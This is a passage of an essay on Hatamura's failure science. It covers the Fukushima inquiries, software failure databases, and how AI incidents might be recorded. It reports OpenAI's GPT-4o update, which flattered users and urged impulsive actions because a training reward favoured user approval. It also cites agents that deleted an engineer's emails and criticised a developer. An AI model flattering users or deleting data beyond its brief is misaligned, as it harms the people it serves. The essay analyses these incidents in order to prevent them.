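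The commission got further on the question that had puzzled Hatamura. It found that instead of pressing TEPCO to prepare for a complete blackout, the regulators had asked the company to explain why such preparations were unnecessary. A future regulator can learn much more from this finding than from a general remark about not seeing what one doesn't want to see.

The commission's legal powers did not help it determine whether the earthquake had damaged the pipes of Unit 1 before the tsunami arrived. The commission thought it might have, but the government committee concluded that the earthquake had done no major damage, according to Eco-Business' *Final report of government investigation panel on Fukushima accident released*. Nobody could go in and check, and the new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, was still working through the dispute in its *Interim Report* (2014).

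Critics had reason to expect the government committee to be lenient. Its job included investigating the conduct of the cabinet and the ministries, yet the cabinet had appointed it and ministry officials did much of its work. Some also said it could achieve nothing important without legal force. Hatamura replied that they had gone quiet once they saw how much the interim report contained. The final report is a better answer to the critics, because in it the committee criticised TEPCO for showing little enthusiasm for investigating its own accident, and NISA for opposing a 2006 plan to improve emergency preparations because it might alarm residents. The committee also judged that Kan, who had appointed it, did more harm than good by intervening.

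*Lessons From Fukushima* (2013) compared these two inquiries with a private one and TEPCO's own. It found some bias in the reports but broad agreement on the fundamental problems, and recommended using all four together. It is also reasonable to use the two inquiries' methods together. Private interviews are suited to learning what an operator believed when he looked at a gauge, but public hearings with legal force are better for learning why a regulator let a company off, because the people who know have the most to lose by saying so.

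Asia Pacific Initiative's *10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2022) records that criminal proceedings revealed more about how TEPCO's management had put off tsunami measures. The courts acquitted the executives, but the proceedings show that a search for culprits can also produce knowledge, contrary to what Hatamura's rule suggests, though here it took years longer than either inquiry.

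### Yoshida's testimony

The committee's most important witness was Masao Yoshida, who managed the plant during the accident. Its interviewers questioned him for about 28 hours in 2011. He had reason to fear blame, because in 2008 he had run the TEPCO department that dealt with a new and much higher tsunami estimate. He later asked the government in writing to keep the record of these interviews from third parties, saying that he might have confused some events and that readers might take everything he said as fact. He died in July 2013.

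In May 2014 the *Asahi Shimbun*, a national newspaper that had obtained the transcript, reported that about 650 workers, roughly 90% of those on site, had fled to a neighbouring plant against Yoshida's orders. Other newspapers obtained the transcript and disputed this. Yoshida had said that his instruction hadn't reached the workers as he meant it, and that on reflection they had been right to go there. On 11 September 2014 the government published his testimony, arguing that selective reporting had already caused what he feared. The *Asahi* retracted its story the same day.

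A strong argument for publication is that it cleared the workers of a false accusation. But it overrode the wishes of a man who could no longer object. The cabinet had abolished the committee in September 2012, according to the committee's archive page, and its records had stayed with the government, so the committee couldn't defend any understanding it had with him. A chairman's assurance lasts only while the people who hold the files choose to respect it. For confidentiality to survive a leak, a change of government or the witness's death, a law has to say who may open the record and when. Even then, an inquiry should warn witnesses that it can't promise absolute secrecy.

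### Did the nuclear sector learn?

Japan changed its nuclear regulation quickly. In September 2012 it replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which is separate from the ministry that promotes nuclear power. The new authority required stronger protection against earthquakes and tsunamis, and measures to limit severe accidents.

Later researchers doubt that the thinking changed as much. *Structural Ignorance of Expertise in Nuclear Safety Controversies* (2021) examines what became of probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely different chains of failure are and how much harm they would do. Used well, it can show engineers that their basic assumptions are wrong. The authority requires plants to carry out these assessments, but when it reviews measures against severe accidents, it takes the results into account only if they reveal a significant type of accident missing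 from its own list. It judges the measures themselves by the older method of analysing prescribed accidents. The study concludes that regulators and industry still avoid conflict, prefer automatic decisions and overlook uncomfortable knowledge. It also cites Kohta Juraku's finding that the official investigations had worked as a process of forgetting.

Asia Pacific Initiative, the think tank behind the ten-year review, reached a similar view. It describes Japanese regulation as "homework style", in which the regulator anticipates as many events as it can and sets requirements for each. Under the alternative, the regulator sets an objective, such as preventing harm to residents, and the operator works out how to meet it. An operator that has met every requirement can easily believe its plant is safe, and that belief left Fukushima unprepared. The review judged that TEPCO's own reform was still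 only midway.

These are qualitative judgments from documents and interviews, and neither work can show how the plants would cope with another disaster. But the judgments support a doubt Hatamura raised soon after the inquiry, when the government planned to restart reactors that passed stress tests. He called the plan questionable because tighter checks still miss what their writers failed to imagine.

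## Can AI incidents be recorded and learned from in Hatamura's way?

Japanese software engineers have applied failure science to ordinary computer systems for about twenty years, but I have found no published proposal in Japanese or English to use Hatamura's method on AI incidents. The comparison that follows is therefore new.

### Failure science in software

In 2004 the Fujitsu group tried Hatamura's tools on information systems and found that they didn't fit without changes, because software failures are hard to see, can surface long after their causes, and are hard to trace to the people and processes behind them. The group therefore rewrote the Failure Mandalas for managers of development projects, keeping causes such as disregard of tradition and adding others such as unsettled specifications and lack of time. It also dropped results that its sample cases lacked or that seemed unlikely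 in its field, including injury and death, which an AI version would have to restore.

The group also proposed a way to find relevant cases without knowing what to search for. A manager scores the current project on a checklist, and the database adds up the differences between those scores and the scores of each earlier project that failed. In an example with five questions, the totals for four earlier projects were 8, 1, 2 and 8, so the manager would read about the second and third. The group didn't report whether a close match predicted a similar failure.

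NEC Solution Innovators, a software company with over 12,000 staff, took up failure science after frequent mistakes at work in 2018. Its staff already asked "why?" several times after each mistake, but they kept settling on another reminder or check. In 2019 about 600 of them attended a seminar by Tetsuya Hamaguchi, who teaches his own version of the subject. According to the company's slides for a software quality symposium, *失敗学のすゝめ* (2024) ("An Encouragement of Failure Science"), its quality managers still use the method on serious faults, but the method's spread among ordinary teams slowed amid remote work and reorganisation.

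Hamaguchi defines a failure as something a person did in the belief that it was right, so only a person can commit one. The analyst looks for the person's excuse and then for the trap, which is the reason the excuse didn't hold. In his example, a nurse gave a patient someone else's medicine at lunch. The nurse had looked at the patient's face and asked the patient to confirm the name, and the patient had said yes. But the patient was hard of hearing, and the two patients looked alike. The trap was that nobody could reliably identify patients once they had left their beds. The general lesson is that a thing can't be identified once it is separated from its label. The hospital can fix this with wristbands. An office can apply the same lesson by putting the client's name in the file name instead of relying on the folder.

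Hamaguchi rejects excuses phrased as negatives, such as "I didn't check enough", because people only think of them afterwards. By that rule, many terms in Hatamura's Cause Mandala, such as "insufficient precaution", are hindsight. This correction is useful because nobody can do much about insufficient precaution without knowing what precaution the person believed they were taking.

The company has also used generative AI to identify possible failures that haven't happened yet. Staff enter a trap and a type of work, and the model lists ways the trap could arise there. For internal system maintenance, one listed failure was that people might store backups separately from their version records and then not know which backup to restore. These were trials, and the company gave no evidence that they had prevented a fault. The trials also used AI to study other kinds of failure, not failures of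 AI itself.

Koichi Bando has spent two decades collecting failures of computer systems without relying on Hatamura's scheme. His work with Mukaidono, *Collection and Analysis of Examples of Failures in Information Systems* (2001), already drew on newspapers. In *Attempt to Predict Failure Case Classification in a Failure Database* (2021), Bando and Tanaka trained neural networks to sort 2,585 failures of Japanese telecommunications and financial systems from 2000 to 2015. On 200 test cases, the best network assigned the right detailed category 92.4% of the time, which makes it practical to classify a large collection consistently. But the categories describe what users experienced, such as a suspended service, so they can't replace a scenario that explains how the failure happened.

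### How people record AI incidents now

The AI Incident Database (AIID), one of the largest public collections, also relies mainly on press reports. Its founder, Sean McGregor, began work on it in 2018 because companies kept repeating each other's mistakes. In *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, McGregor (2020) took aviation as his model, which improved its safety by collecting records of its failures.

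Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and editors group the reports by event. The database accepts alleged near harm as well as harm, so it can include the near misses that Hatamura valued, though few of these are likely to be reported in newspapers. It held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in March 2025, and its incident numbers had reached 1,677 by September 2026.

Editors of the AI Incident Database can classify an incident under several schemes. They applied three to *Incident 71*, a low-speed collision between a Google self-driving car and a bus in 2016. One scheme, GMF (for goals, methods and failures), covers technical causes, and the editors chose the label "specification". Another, from MIT, distinguishes harm caused by a person from harm caused by an AI system. Such labels help people count incidents and search for them, but they don't connect a background cause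 to a decision and a result, as Hatamura's scenario does.

Critics have argued that press reports lack the technical detail developers need to avoid the same mistake. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) accept this in *From Incidents to Insights*, but point to the first pedestrian death caused by an autonomous vehicle as an exception. Official investigators published their findings on that death, which allowed another researcher to identify 24 cultural, organisational and technical sources of risk. Most AI incidents get no such investigation. The AI Incident Database (AIID) tried to fill the gap by inviting organisations to report on their own incidents. Schwartz (2022), in *Introducing AI Incident Responses*, modelled this initiative on computer security. Since it began, only 5.8% of new incidents have drawn a response.

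Richards and colleagues think the press reports can instead teach how companies and the public react to harm. In the incidents they studied, a proper response was no more likely when the developer could be identified, and there was tentative evidence that organisations received fuller responses than individual users. Demand for new laws was greatest after deepfakes whose makers nobody could identify. The researchers warn that the database isn't a representative sample. Their findings could help lawmakers, but engineers also need to know how a failure happened in order to prevent another.

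McGregor himself now sees an impasse, because a company that writes down a harm and its causes may have to hand the document to people suing it (McGregor, 2026, *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*). In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while about 2,000 other lawsuits awaited the outcome. Companies collect complaints and bug reports but don't describe them as harms. McGregor wants their lawyers to turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to liability.

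Few laws compel companies to disclose more. McGregor notes that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 require reports to the authorities only for the most serious or safety-critical incidents, and that nobody has yet built a system to analyse and distribute such reports at scale. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, would define types of incident and create a path to federal reporting. Under Japan's lighter AI law of 2025, companies are expected to cooperate with the government, which can investigate cases where AI has harmed people's rights and give guidance. The law sets no fines and no general duty to report incidents.

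McGregor advises governments to start with security incidents, because governments have long experience of sharing information about software vulnerabilities and companies are less resistant to reporting these incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) instead covers harms to safety and rights, and excludes attacks by outsiders. Failure science is more useful for the incidents covered by this paper, since it studies what people did when they meant no harm.

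### The flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users too much. On 2 May the company published an unusually full explanation, *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*. One could record that account under Hatamura's six items as follows.

| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Incident | An update made ChatGPT flatter users, confirm their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. |
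| Sequence | OpenAI combined several changes, including a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its standard tests and a small trial with users went well, but some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. OpenAI released it on 25 April. |
| Presumed cause | The new reward weakened an existing one that had kept flattery in check, and no pre-release test measured flattery. |
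| Response | OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. It promised to block future releases over problems of behaviour, even when the figures look good. |
| Overview | OpenAI trained a model partly on what users liked, put favourable results above its testers' doubts, and withdrew the model within days. |
| Knowledge formulation | Users' approval doesn't show that a product is good for them, so test for harm separately. |

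Much of the scenario fits Hatamura's terms. The cause is "misjudgment", specifically "narrow outlook", together with "insufficient prior research". "Planning and design" covers the choice of a new reward. The decision to release the model is harder to place, because most of the terms for human behaviour suit someone operating a machine better than someone approving a product. A writer could record the result as harm that hasn't happened yet, since OpenAI described risks to users but no particular injury.

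None of Hatamura's terms suits the model's own behaviour. Its flattery isn't an action in his sense, because no person did it. A writer could call it a malfunction and put it under the result, but that would be misleading, because the model did what its training had rewarded.

Hamaguchi's questions are more informative than the coding. OpenAI's excuse was that the people who tried the model liked it, and the trap was that people can like flattery that does them no good. The lesson in the table comes from that trap. OpenAI drew a different lesson, that experts' unease can be reason enough to stop a release. Hamaguchi expects a case to yield several lessons, and a drug company or a car maker could use either of these.

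OpenAI's account is weakest on background. The company named nobody and didn't describe what the people who approved the release were thinking, including whether they considered a deadline or a competitor. Hatamura would have wanted interviews. Without them, a writer could only guess whether commercial pressure played a part.

### What carries over

The GPT-4o lesson is not the only one that applies to other fields, and there is some evidence that software failures repeat. *FAIL* (2024) used language models to analyse 2,457 software failures in the news and classed 85% as recurring. In 53% of cases, similar failures had happened at several organisations, and in 77%, they had happened more than once at the same organisation. These figures cover all kinds of software and depend on how loosely one defines "similar", but they support Hatamura's view that most failures repeat ones somebody already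 knew about. They also suggest that a company should start with its own failures, which seem to recur more often than those of other organisations.

Recording the background of an incident would help AI developers too. An engineer who reads only that OpenAI released a flattering chatbot may think the company should have tested it. If the engineer also learns that OpenAI did test it and got good results, they have reason to wonder what their own tests miss.

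Hatamura's idea of a short list that everyone must know is easy to adopt. *Five AI Fails (and How We Can Learn from Them)* (2021), from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, is close to it in length. But it appeared before ChatGPT, so somebody would have to keep replacing the cases. The AIID is more than five times the size that Hatamura thought a company could use, but it can supply cases for such a list, and teachers can use it directly. Richards and colleagues cite a machine learning course in which using it improved students' understanding of AI harms and made those harms seem more urgent. This is a better result than one would expect from Hatamura's low opinion of raw cases, although concern about harm doesn't show that a student can prevent it.

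### Where the method strains

Hatamura's action terms describe only what people do, but AI agents now carry out tasks for people. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) cites incidents in which one agent deleted a Meta engineer's emails and another criticised a developer for rejecting its code. An entry on the deleted emails should record the human decision to give the agent access to the mailbox, because people can change that decision, but it should also record the deletion. The simplest fix is to keep the human action and add the system's behaviour as a separate step before the result.

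This extra step would also need an explanation, and a model's own account of why it acted is poor evidence. Yusaku Okada's laboratory at Keio University suggests treating hallucination, in which a model produces plausible falsehoods, as behaviour that recurs under particular prompts and contexts, much as human error recurs under time pressure. Investigators can test this by running the model again and changing one condition at a time. Hatamura wanted such experiments for Fukushima too, and with AI they are often inexpensive if the company has kept the model and a record of its inputs.

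Even then, nobody may know what happened inside the model. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response (Summary Edition)* (2026) lists this opacity among AI's inherent characteristics. Hatamura has a term for unknown causes, but writers could apply it to almost any AI incident. They can avoid this by recording what is known about the conditions and the human decisions, and marking the rest as a guess. They can also record what the Fujitsu group calls the "rollback point", the last moment when someone could have prevented the failure. For GPT-4o, this was the decision to release, which OpenAI could identify while still unsure how its changes had combined to produce the flattery.

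AI systems also change within months, so a lesson about one model may be out of date before anyone reads it. Hatamura's timetable of 200 years of failures is far too slow for AI. Hamaguchi answers that technology changes the final event but people keep falling into the same traps. This is convincing for the GPT-4o case, because companies will go on measuring what users like, but less convincing for a lesson about how to phrase an instruction to a particular model. Entries should therefore give the model's version and date, and an editor should remove technical advice once it no longer applies.

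Liability is a harder problem, because it stops people from writing the entry. Japan has a partial answer for ordinary software. Since 2013 the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a government body, has brought together IT departments from about ten industries to share their system failures under a duty of confidentiality, as Yamashita (2017) explained in a talk for the agency. The agency publishes the resulting lessons and summarises them in its *教訓集ダイジェスト* ("Digest of Lessons"). AI companies could do the same, but a promise of confidentiality between companies may not stop a court from demanding the documents, and the Yoshida testimony shows that such assurances can fail later. McGregor's proposal to have lawyers translate incidents into requirements is safer for the company, but other engineers would lose the background that makes a case convincing. A law that kept such records out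 of lawsuits would work better, as long as victims could still obtain the underlying facts by other means.

The most serious objection is that an AI failure might leave nobody alive to study it. Hatamura's idea of a good failure, one that reveals something nobody understood, assumes that the damage is bearable. Yampolskiy (2018), in *Predicting future AI failures from historic examples*, argued that AI safety requires stopping every attack on a system's safeguards, and that this is impossible. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that AI developers often keep the habits of consumer software, where a failure is only an inconvenience.

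The best reply is Hatamura's inverse planning, which can be done before a disaster happens. A company could imagine, for example, that its system had shut down a power grid, and work out the steps that would lead there. It could then check past incidents and near misses for steps that had already occurred separately. Generative AI could suggest more steps, as it did for NEC Solution Innovators, though there it started from a trap that people already knew. This would make some first catastrophes less likely or less severe, but the company would still need another way to judge whether a system is too dangerous to release.
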